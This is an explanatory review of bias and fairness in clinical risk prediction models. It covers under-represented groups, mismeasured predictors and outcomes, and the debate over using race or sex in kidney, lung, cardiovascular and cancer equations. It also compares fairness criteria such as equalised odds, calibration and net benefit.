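Sampling bias arises when the training data include too few members of a group. The model may then fit the majority and apply the majority's patterns to everyone else. Paulus and Kent give the example of genetic risk scores, which come mostly from data on people of European descent and generally perform very poorly in others. They add that a shortage of minority patients does no harm if the majority's patterns also hold for the minority. In the blood pressure example, a model trained only on group A would have given correct risks for group B.

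Developers often attribute a model's poorer performance in a group to having too few patients from that group, without testing the explanation. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* reports an AUC of 0.82 in Black patients and 0.85 in White patients, and suggests that the larger number of White patients in the records may be a reason. But the AUC was also lower in patients aged 65 and over (0.82) than in those aged 50 to 64 (0.86), so differences in patient mix, such as age, could also contribute.

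A learning curve can help show whether more data from the affected group would improve the model's performance in that group. The developer retrains the model with more and more patients from the group while keeping the rest of the data fixed. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a model that warns of deterioration on hospital wards. The model's AUC was 0.99 overall but 0.81 in patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. With about 2,000 training examples from this group, the AUC rose to about the level of many other weak groups, and performance across all patients improved too. If the curve had stayed flat, collecting more of the same data would not have helped.

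Small numbers also make a gap hard to measure. *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* found that its models performed worse for participants of colour, but there were only 20 of them, 13% of the sample, and the study advises caution about the comparison. If a model flags 8 of the 10 patients in a group who have the outcome, its measured true positive rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. Choosing a threshold to equalise this estimate with another group's could easily widen the real gap.

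The groups with the largest gaps may also be ones nobody thought to check. Nine of the 13 weak groups that Subbaswamy and colleagues found were defined by combinations of characteristics, like the patients with anaemia and lung disease. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) search for such groups by repeatedly splitting patients where predicted risks differ most from outcomes. They applied the method to six models that predict death after a heart attack and found that age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. They warn that estimates for very small groups can be unstable.

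### Predictors that mean different things

Paulus and Kent call it "feature bias" when a predictor's meaning differs between groups. A previous hospital admission may indicate more severe illness in a group that has trouble getting admitted, and a missing diagnosis may be less reassuring in a group that rarely sees a doctor.

Suppose diabetes affects 20% of both groups, and the risk of a heart attack is 30% with diabetes and 10% without. Doctors have recorded every case of diabetes in group A but only half of those in group B. A model trained on group A flags people with recorded diabetes. It flags 43% of the people who go on to have a heart attack in group A but only 21% in group B, although the two groups are equally healthy. People in group B with no recorded diabetes have an average risk of about 12%, but the model predicts 10%.

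Weighting could hide this problem. If an evaluator weighted the population to match group B's recorded diabetes, the true positive rate would be 23%, close to the group's actual 21%. The evaluator might conclude that group B had less diabetes. An evaluator needs to know whether a variable measures the same thing in both groups before using it to explain a gap.

Equalising the true positive rates would not correct the records either. The records don't show which people in group B have undiagnosed diabetes, so to find more heart attacks the model would have to flag people without a recorded diagnosis more or less at random. A blood test for diabetes would help far more. If that isn't possible, the developer could drop the unreliable predictor or let its weight differ between groups, which requires the model to use group membership.

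Presentation shift can limit what any correction achieves. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) notes that a disease that looks different across groups may not be equally predictable in all of them. If early disease barely shows on an X-ray, a model will miss more cases in the group whose patients are scanned earlier in the disease. Better images or another test could narrow that gap, but equalising the error rates without new information might mean detecting fewer cases in the other group or raising more false alarms.

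### Patients missing from the data

The analysis so far assumes that the data represent the patients doctors will use the model on. Selection can break this assumption even in a very large dataset. Pfohl and colleagues show that the effect depends on what determines who enters the data.

If a patient's entry into the dataset depends only on the inputs, group membership or both, the best model that uses the inputs and group membership stays accurate for everyone. Older patients may be over-represented, for example, but the estimated risk at each age is still correct. The model can be inaccurate when the outcome itself affects entry.

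Pfohl and colleagues simulated two mechanisms of this kind. In one, 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it entered the data. A true risk of 20% would then appear as 33% in either group. The predictions would be too high, but a given score would still correspond to the same true risk in both groups. A developer who knew the true outcome rate could apply the same correction to everyone.

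In the other mechanism, selection also depended on the group. The data included 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of people with the outcome in the first group and only 25% in the second. A true risk of 20% would therefore appear as 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. The hospital data on deprivation and heart attacks described earlier had a similar fault, since among people without a heart attack, better-off people were more likely to have a record than deprived people.

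A model trained on such data can look perfectly calibrated in each group when the developer tests it on more of the same data. Equalising error rates among these patients may not equalise them among the people the model will be used on. Weighting the data helps only if the developer knows how patients were selected. The developer needs outside evidence about who is missing, for instance from a population survey or a disease registry.

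### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Label bias is also hard to detect. Paulus and Kent say that checking performance in each group can generally reveal feature and sampling bias, but may miss label bias because the outcome used for the check is itself biased. Unequal testing or treatment can distort an outcome. Developers can also introduce label bias by predicting a convenient outcome instead of the one they care about.

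The best-known case concerns an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

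The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's health care costs, and it predicted them well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system may all contribute to this gap. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated the needs of Black patients.

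To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on patients' actual illness that year, which no model could know in advance, so 46.5% overstates what a better model would achieve.

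In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same data to predict different outcomes.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
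| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, without any fairness constraint. That group then accounted for less spending and more illness. Which model is better depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or to help the sickest patients. Neither cost nor illness directly measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme.

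Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then tried a new outcome that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Equalising error rates for cost instead would have left the model predicting the wrong outcome.

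A model can learn label bias even without the sensitive attribute as an input. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes an experiment with 11 combinations of medical images and patient groups. The researchers relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained models on these labels and tested them on the correct ones. When the images clearly revealed group membership, as chest X-rays reveal sex, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group and the other group was mostly unaffected. When the images revealed little about group membership, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models learned what disease looked like from the correctly labelled group.

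Adding data from a disadvantaged group can make a model worse for that group if the labels are biased. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that having too few members of the group in the training data had no clear effect on fairness by itself, whereas biased labels consistently harmed the group. Even when label bias was fairly weak, the group could be better off if developers left it out of the training data. A hospital should therefore check how it records patients' outcomes before it recruits more of them to close a performance gap.

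When no better outcome measure is available, a fairness constraint may be a reasonable substitute. Suppose a disease affects 20% of both groups, but the records contain only half of group B's cases. The recorded rates are then 20% for group A and 10% for group B, and a model trained on them will flag too few people in group B. Requiring the model to flag equal shares of both groups would bring those shares closer to the true rates. *How to be fair?* (2024) works out which datasets could have arisen from equal true rates and biased labels. It found this origin improbable for one of the two datasets it examined and possible for the other. However, the constraint corrects only how many people the model flags, so the model may still flag the wrong people within group B.

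The recorded rates could also be correct. If the disease really is half as common in group B, equal shares would be a mistake. As with the outcome rates in the sepsis example, the hospital cannot tell from the records alone which explanation is right. It could give the same test to a random sample of patients from both groups and count how many in each group have the disease.

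## Whether race or sex should be an input to the model

A developer who trusts the recorded outcomes still has to decide whether the model should use race or sex. In three of the four settings that Pfohl and colleagues analysed, even the best possible model may be miscalibrated for some groups unless it uses group membership as an input. Many doctors nevertheless want race left out, and since 2021 developers have removed it from widely used equations for kidney function, lung function and cardiovascular risk. The kidney and cardiovascular equations still use sex.

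### The case for leaving race out

Critics of race adjustment object that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for a person's ancestry or the conditions they have lived in. A formula that adjusts for race can make the effects of poverty or poor care look like part of the patient's biology, so nobody looks for the cause.

Adjusting lung function for race is the oldest example. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, trace it to the nineteenth century, when the plantation doctor Samuel Cartwright compared enslaved Black Americans with free White Americans. He found about 20% lower lung function in the enslaved group and took this as evidence that Black people were suited to slavery. A 1974 study of asbestos workers reported a 13% difference without properly accounting for living conditions, and manufacturers later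 built modified versions of that figure into lung function equipment around the world. Doctors using the equipment could then read a low result in a Black patient as normal.

Using race can also carry past disadvantage into new decisions. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* examines a model that selects people for screening by how many days of life they can expect to gain from it. The model predicts both death from lung cancer and death from any cause. African Americans have a lower life expectancy, which reduces their expected gain. Some narrowly missed the 16.2-day threshold for this reason, with an average expected gain of 15.5 days.

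### The case for including it

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), by the economist Charles Manski, treats race as one more observable characteristic that may help to predict disease. Manski sees no need to show that race causes the illness, because a prediction needs only an association. He answers the objection that many patients take offence at the use of race by saying that this should not stop efforts to make risk assessment as accurate as possible. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) adds that critics have not explained why a social category cannot be a suitable predictor, and that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce disparities.

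This argument works best for non-polar decisions, where each patient wants an accurate score, and it assumes that outcomes are recorded correctly. In the earlier example, where the records contained only half of group B's cases, a model that uses group membership would predict an average risk of 10% in group B instead of the true 20%. If the groups were equally large, a model that could not distinguish them would predict an average of 15% in both, which is closer to the truth for group B.

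Leaving race out can also harm minorities, as the lung cancer screening model shows. Without race, the part of the model that predicts lung cancer death substantially underestimated African Americans' risk. The part that predicts death from any cause underestimated the life expectancy of Hispanic and Asian Americans, so some who would benefit greatly from screening would lose eligibility.

*Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* proposes a third option, "counterfactual eligibility". The model keeps race, but people also qualify if they would have been excluded only because their racial group has a lower life expectancy. No group loses eligibility, but the clinic has to scan more people, and if it had no spare capacity, someone else would have to wait.

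### A test in colorectal cancer

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of handling race in models that predict the risk of recurrence within three years. It used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer in one Southern Californian health system. Doctors could use such a prediction to decide how closely to follow a patient.

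The first model omitted race and ethnicity. The second included them and let their effect vary with the stage of the cancer. The third let the effect of every predictor vary between groups, and the fourth consisted of four separate models, one for each group. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the patients and tested them on the rest.

Without race, the model was well calibrated overall but not among Black patients, for whom the calibration slope was 1.51 instead of the ideal 1. Its predictions for Black patients were too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. Including race brought the slope to 1.09. The effect on error rates at a threshold of 5% was less clear. In the table, net benefit is a percentage of the highest achievable value.

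| Group | Missed recurrences, without → with race | False positive rate, without → with race | Net benefit, without → with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

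With race included, the model detected more recurrences in the three minority groups and fewer among White patients. The largest gap in false positive rates between groups also widened, from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. The extra false positives may be acceptable, because Khor and colleagues considered a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test and chose a low threshold for that reason. But net benefit, which already reflects that preference, fell slightly among Black patients. Among Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit (67.5%) than any of the four models.

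Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. Their best evidence is the improved calibration. They also count a smaller gap in AUC, but this is levelling down. The gap shrank mainly because the AUC among Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and no group's AUC rose. In the Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group, the drop in missed cases from 10% to 1.6% represents only about five patients, because the group had about 60 recurrences.

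The two more elaborate models, which let every predictor's effect vary by group, had worse calibration overall, and especially among Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. The researchers think the groups were too small for such models.

### When the records are less reliable for one group

Race can also help a model allow for an input that is less reliable in one group, like the under-recorded diabetes in the previous section. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this using family history of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black.

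Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to develop colorectal cancer over ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). Yet fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%), and more said they didn't know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants and made no detectable difference among Black participants.

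In a model without race, family history had to carry the same weight for everyone, and it raised the odds by 26%. In the race-adjusted model, it raised the odds by 80% for White participants and 2% for Black participants. The race-adjusted model also gave Black participants without a reported family history 38% higher odds than similar White participants.

Adding race increased the overall AUC only from 0.606 to 0.613, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have seen little reason to include it. But the model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants, and adding race improved calibration in both groups. It also raised the proportion of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66% to 74%.

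Most of that rise probably came from the higher starting odds for Black participants, since only 7% of the sample reported a family history. Zink and colleagues suggest that unequal screening, care and environments, along with missing family histories, contribute to those odds. Their results held when they added education, income and insurance to the model. They see race adjustment as a way to cope with poor data, and want better data in the long run.

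### How often the decision changes

Better calibration helps a patient only if it changes a decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, measured how often this happens, using US survey data on about 18,000 adults. Their model without race predicted diabetes risk from age and body mass index. Asian people with a predicted risk of 1% had a diabetes rate of about 2%, and White people with a predicted risk of 2% had a rate just under 1.5%.

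At a screening threshold of 1.5%, adding race to the model left the recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black people. Coots and colleagues valued finding a case at 70 times the cost of screening someone, so screening a person with a true risk of 2% has an expected benefit of 0.02 × 70, or 1.4 times its cost. If screening costs $100, this person loses a net $40 by missing it. The average gain from including race was only about $1.50 per person. It was nearly $8 for Asian people and close to zero for Black and Hispanic people.

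Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found a similar pattern in three other diseases. The gains below are in net benefit, where 1 is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has or will develop the disease.

| Disease | Same decision with and without race | Net benefit per 10,000 people without race | Gain from adding race |
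|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains are small because decisions change only for patients near the threshold. With a statin threshold of 7.5%, a patient with a true risk of 8% and a predicted risk of 7% misses a treatment whose net value is only 0.5% of the full benefit.

This changes when statins are scarce. If only people with a predicted risk above 12% can have them, a patient with a true risk of 13% and a predicted risk of 11% loses 5.5 points. In that scenario, including race in the model raised net benefit among Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of 533, but lower-risk patients in other groups lost priority.

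These estimates assume that the original models, which used race, were accurate. The researchers made the race-free versions by averaging each person's predictions across races. A developer who instead retrained a model without race and added other informative inputs might lose less accuracy.

### Kidney function and the transplant queue

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, this could delay a transplant, because patients not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time only when their estimate falls to 20. If a Black patient's estimate was 18 before the multiplier, the laboratory would report 21, and the patient would have to get sicker to qualify.

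Developers could remove race by deleting its multiplier from the 2009 equation or by fitting a new equation without it. In a validation sample of 4,050 people, the 2009 equation overestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units. With the multiplier deleted, it underestimated function in them by 7.1. The new equation, adopted in 2021, underestimated function by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in everyone else. Its error for Black participants was about as large as that of the original 2009 equation, but underestimating kidney function brings a transplant sooner.

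A better blood test may remove the need to choose whether to include race. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, pooled studies that compared estimates of kidney function with direct measurements. Equations based only on cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were off by an average of 0.5 units in Black participants and 0.1 in others.

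The US transplant network barred race-based estimates from July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to credit Black candidates for the waiting time they had lost. HealthDay (2026) reports that Khazanchi and colleagues studied the credits among 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a credit, and the median credit was 1.7 years. When the policy began, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among other candidates. Rates then declined slowly in all groups. The study measures the effect of the credits, which compensated for past use of the old equation, so it cannot show what effect the new equation would have had without them.

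Many eligible patients gained no waiting time. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings had their waiting time changed in the first year. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) found that 109 of 274 eligible patients at a Chicago hospital gained time. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory result on file. A patient who saw few doctors before starting dialysis may have no old blood test to prove the delay.

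The new equation had different effects elsewhere. In the cohort in *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for kidney disease, which could delay their diagnosis. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found little change in diagnoses among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. That study also counted people as having kidney disease if they had enough protein in their urine, which does not depend on the equation. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* found minimal effects on the dosing of diabetes drugs in 300 Black patients.

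### Lung function

Lung function equations calculate how much air a healthy person of the patient's age, sex and height would breathe out, and doctors compare the patient's result with that. Suppose the expected volume for a man is 4.0 litres under the equation for White patients and 3.5 litres under the one for Black patients. If he breathes out 3.0 litres, his result is 75% of the expected volume under the first equation and 86% under the second, so race affects whether his lungs count as impaired.

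In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single lung function equation for everyone. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* describes this "race-neutral" equation as a weighted average of the old race-specific ones. The evidence for omitting race is stronger for lung function than for diabetes screening. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, low lung function has similar implications for mortality across racial groups, and adjusting for race does not improve the prediction of clinical events.

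*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that switching to race-neutral equations raised the graded severity of impairment in 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it in 19.3% of White patients. More Black patients might then get early treatment. Horsfall and colleagues review studies projecting that twice as many Black adults would qualify for disability compensation, and that Black candidates would wait 4.3 fewer days for a lung transplant.

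Because of the same reclassification, Black patients could lose jobs that require a lung test, such as firefighting, or be denied surgery. When researchers gave US surgeons hypothetical cases, referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery fell from 79% with the old equation to 53% with the new one. The patients' lungs were the same under both equations, so surgeons may need to revise their cut-offs rather than return to the old equation.

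### The PREVENT equations

The developers of PREVENT left race out because readers might take it to imply a genetic difference. Doctors can optionally add a deprivation index based on the patient's postcode, but *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* objects that an area's average may be wrong for an individual. In that study, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Leaving race out of its model would lower the prediction for a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points, so the other inputs accounted for much of the gap. These patients were at unusually high risk, so the figure may not apply to the general population.

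The changes in statin eligibility that Diao and colleagues estimated cannot be attributed to removing race alone, because the new guideline also changed the threshold and the equations differ in other ways. The averaging exercise in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* better isolates the effect of race. It suggests that removing race leads to underestimates of cardiovascular risk in Black people but changes few decisions at a threshold of 7.5%.

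### Sex as an input

The kidney equation that dropped race still includes sex. For a 50-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dl, it estimates a filtration rate of about 69 ml/min/1.73 m² for a woman and 92 for a man, because women on average have less muscle and so produce less creatinine. Developers once justified the adjustment for Black patients with a similar claim about muscle, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception unsupported by evidence. Sex is also only a rough guide to muscle, and a better measurement than creatinine reduces the need for it. The equation that uses cystatin C alone adjusts the estimate for women by only about 7%.

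Differences between women and men can also have social causes, such as smoking, working conditions and how readily doctors order tests. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women, a model that uses sex may learn to underestimate women's risk. Omitting sex would hide that pattern but might also remove information about a real biological difference. Developers should therefore ask what sex stands for in their model. If it stands for a hormone level or an organ, it would be better to record that directly, because recorded sex may be misleading for a patient who takes hormones or has had the organ removed.

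### Why omission does not give counterfactual fairness

Horsfall and colleagues note that when a model omits race, inputs such as insurance status and patterns of illness can act as proxies for it. *RIDDLE* (2017) even proposes using patients' disease histories to fill in missing race and ethnicity data.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a patient's prediction would have been the same if their sensitive attribute had been different and the variables it affects had changed accordingly. Suppose deprivation raises a person's blood pressure by 10 points, and a model adds 2 percentage points of risk for that increase. A deprived patient with a predicted risk of 12% would have had a predicted risk of 10% if they had not been deprived. The model is therefore not counterfactually fair, even though deprivation is not an input.

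Correlation alone does not cause this problem. In the causal graph in the first section, childhood diabetes leads to deprivation, not the other way round. A model that used only childhood diabetes would predict higher risks for deprived patients on average. But changing a patient's deprivation would not change their childhood diabetes, so their prediction would stay the same.

The developer could make the blood pressure model counterfactually fair by subtracting 2 points for deprived patients, which means using deprivation as an input. If higher blood pressure causes heart attacks, the new prediction would be too low for them.

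Other inputs may also contain too little information to replace race in an accurate prediction. Coots and colleagues' race-free diabetes model remained miscalibrated even after they added sex, family history, income, insurance, food security and several body measurements.

### Choosing between the two

Including race makes most sense when patients with the same inputs have different risks in different racial groups and the recorded outcome is reliable. The developer should show that including race improves decisions as well as calibration, and check this in each group. The benefit is likely to be larger when the model is used to ration a scarce service, but so is the loss to patients who move down the list. When a group is small, a single adjustment for race is safer than a separate model for that group.

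Leaving race out is better when the adjustment rests on a doubtful biological claim, as with creatinine, or makes a harmful difference look normal, as with lung function. It may also be better when the recorded outcome understates a group's illness. Coots and colleagues accept that even where race improves accuracy, a loss of trust in medicine could outweigh a small clinical gain. A developer who removes race should refit the model instead of deleting a coefficient, and then check every threshold that depends on the model.

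Measuring what race or sex stands for is better than including or omitting the variable itself, if the model stays accurate in every group. Cystatin C does this for kidney function, and Khor and colleagues cite work on predicting urinary tract infections in children, where other factors also replaced race. Until such a measurement is available, a hospital can run the model with and without race or sex on its own patients and count those whose care would change.

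## Choosing what to equalise: error rates, calibration or benefit

Once a developer has settled the inputs, the model may still perform differently across groups, and no correction can equalise every measure at once. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) work out which criterion gives every group the same average benefit from decisions based on the model. The criterion depends on how serious each kind of error is and on which patients the developer compares.

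### From costs to criteria

In a simplified version of their argument, a correct prediction is worth 1 to the patient, a false positive reduces that value by α₀ and a false negative reduces it by α₁. A patient who develops sepsis gets 1 if the alert goes off and 1 − α₁ if it doesn't. These patients therefore average 1 − α₁(1 − TPR), where TPR is the group's true positive rate. Patients without sepsis average 1 − α₀ × FPR, where FPR is the group's false positive rate. Both averages are the same in every group exactly when TPR and FPR are the same in every group, which is equalised odds.

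This result depends on comparing patients who turn out to have the same outcome. In the version of the sepsis example with equal error rates, if a missed case reduces benefit by 1 and a false alarm reduces it by 0.1, the average benefit over all patients is 0.944 in the first group and 0.926 in the second. The second group's average is lower because sepsis is more common there, so more cases are missed. Equalised odds gives equal benefit to patients with the same outcome, but it can leave the groups as a whole unequal.

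A developer can also compare patients who received the same prediction. A flagged patient loses α₀ if the alert was false, so flagged patients have an average benefit of 1 − α₀(1 − PPV), where PPV is the positive predictive value. Flagged patients in different groups therefore benefit equally on average only if the groups have the same PPV. Demographic parity requires a different definition of benefit, in which a flag is worth the same amount, b, to every patient, whether or not they have the outcome.

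| Patients compared | Average benefit in a group | What must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the outcome | 1 − α₁(1 − TPR) | True positive rate |
| Those without the outcome | 1 − α₀ × FPR | False positive rate |
| Those flagged | 1 − α₀(1 − PPV) | Positive predictive value |
| Those not flagged | 1 − α₁(1 − NPV) | Negative predictive value (NPV) |
| Everyone, if a flag is always worth b | b × share flagged | Share flagged (demographic parity) |

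### What each criterion assumes

The argument for equalised odds depends on the assumptions that an error is equally harmful in every group and that a perfect model would be best for every patient. Pfohl and colleagues admit that these assumptions oversimplify clinical decisions by ignoring patients' preferences, limits on capacity, differences in how well treatment works and bias in the recorded outcome. They add that researchers often make the same assumptions implicitly when they treat a model's performance as a measure of its benefit.

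The most important assumption is that outcomes are recorded accurately. If doctors diagnose only half of one group's cases, the true positive rate is calculated from that half alone, and equalising it does not help the undiagnosed patients. *Survival After Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*, which describes a model that predicts survival after surgery, advises against error-rate criteria when the outcome may be biased.

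If a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, a developer may want to equalise only the true positive rate, but an alert that flagged every patient would also equalise that rate. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clinical risk models, avoids this problem by recommending that sepsis alerts have equal missed-case rates at a fixed alarm rate. The recommendation rests on a judgement about which error is worse, since the paper's tests used simulated patients.

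In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 fairness metrics and advised against equalised odds, which they consider hard to interpret because it combines the true and false positive rates. A hospital can avoid this problem by reporting the gap between patient groups separately for each rate.

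Demographic parity is justified only if every patient would prefer to be flagged and all would benefit equally from it. Polar decisions, such as allocating places in a care programme, often meet the first condition but not the second. Everyone may want a place, but someone who would otherwise be in and out of hospital probably gains more than someone who would have stayed well. If everyone gained equally, the hospital could allocate places by lottery and would not need a model.

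A better reason for demographic parity is usually that the recorded outcome can't be trusted. When the outcome may reflect unequal access to care, Matos and colleagues recommend metrics that ignore it. They also describe a conditional version of demographic parity, which compares the share flagged in each group among patients who are alike in relevant ways, such as having the same other illnesses. This allows for real differences in health, provided doctors record those illnesses equally well in every group.

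Pfohl and colleagues suggest equal predictive values or calibration when staff have limited capacity and may start to ignore alerts. Limited capacity supports calibration. A nurse with time for 20 visits will find the most cases by seeing the 20 patients at highest risk, so a score of 30% has to mean the same in every group. Alert fatigue depends on how often alerts turn out to be right, so it supports equal positive predictive values, which calibration alone does not guarantee.

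Calibration is also hard to reduce to one number. Matos and colleagues note that common summary measures treat overestimates and underestimates alike, and advise developers to show a calibration plot for each group.

### Equal benefit or the most benefit

Three years later, in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) instead recommended giving each group as much benefit as possible, whether or not the groups' error rates match.

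Both positions can start from the same costs, which set the treatment threshold from the first section at α₀/(α₀ + α₁). If the model is calibrated in every group and the costs are the same for everyone, moving one group's threshold to equalise error rates makes that group worse off on average.

The blood pressure example shows the size of the loss. A threshold of 20% implies that a missed heart attack is four times as bad as a needless treatment. Treating the extra 450 people in group B would avoid 45 missed heart attacks but add 405 needless treatments, which together are as bad as about 101 missed heart attacks.

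Pfohl and colleagues tested their position on models that predict cardiovascular risk and guide statin treatment. No method of training for fairness consistently gave any group more benefit than ordinary training, and strong penalties for unequal error rates clearly reduced the benefit. They limit this conclusion to settings where outcomes are measured equally well in every group and limited treatment capacity does not restrict the choice of threshold. If a treatment is less effective or more harmful in one group, the best threshold differs between groups.

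Someone who still prefers equalised odds must believe that equality between patients with the same outcome justifies some loss of benefit. This view is easier to defend when treatment is scarce, because one group's loss can then make another group's gain possible.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts correct flags and false alarms on one scale. For N patients and a treatment threshold t:

Net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives)/N, where w = t/(1 − t)

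At a threshold of 20%, w is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out one detected case. In the first sepsis group, the alert detected 16 cases and raised 16 false alarms among 100 patients. Its net benefit is (16 − 0.25 × 16)/100, or 0.12, equivalent to detecting 12 cases with no false alarms.

This measure can settle the choice that the first section left open. In the second sepsis group, switching to equal predictive values is worthwhile if the three extra cases outweigh the 13 extra false alarms. This is true when 3 > 13w, which means a threshold below about 19%. The threshold may well be lower than that if an alert only requires a nurse to check the patient, but it will probably be higher if the alert leads to a risky treatment.

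Net benefit is less suitable for comparing groups. With equal error rates, the second group has a net benefit of 0.205, compared with 0.12 in the first, mainly because it has more cases to find. A developer who looked only at net benefit would conclude that the second group was better off, even though the model misses six cases per 100 patients in that group and four in the first.

### Subgroup net benefit

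Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, trace this problem to a term that the standard formula leaves out. Let a, b, c and d be the values of a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative, and let π be the outcome rate. At the best threshold, the average value per patient is:

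U = d − (d − c)π + (a − c) × net benefit

Anyone comparing two models in the same population can ignore d − (d − c)π, because it is the same for both. It is not the same for two groups with different outcome rates. If nobody received treatment, net benefit would be zero in every group, although the group with more disease would be worse off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore put the term back. They set d to 1 and c to 0, which gives:

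Subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × net benefit

The first part, 1 − π, is the share of the group without the outcome, and it describes the group's position before anyone uses the model. The weight λ is the share of the outcome's harm that treatment prevents in a true positive. It is 1 if treatment removes all the harm and 0 if it removes none. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest setting λ to the treatment's relative risk reduction.

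If treatment prevents half the harm of sepsis, the first group rises from 0.80 to 0.86 and the second from 0.70 to about 0.80. The alert helps the second group more, but that group is still worse off than the first.

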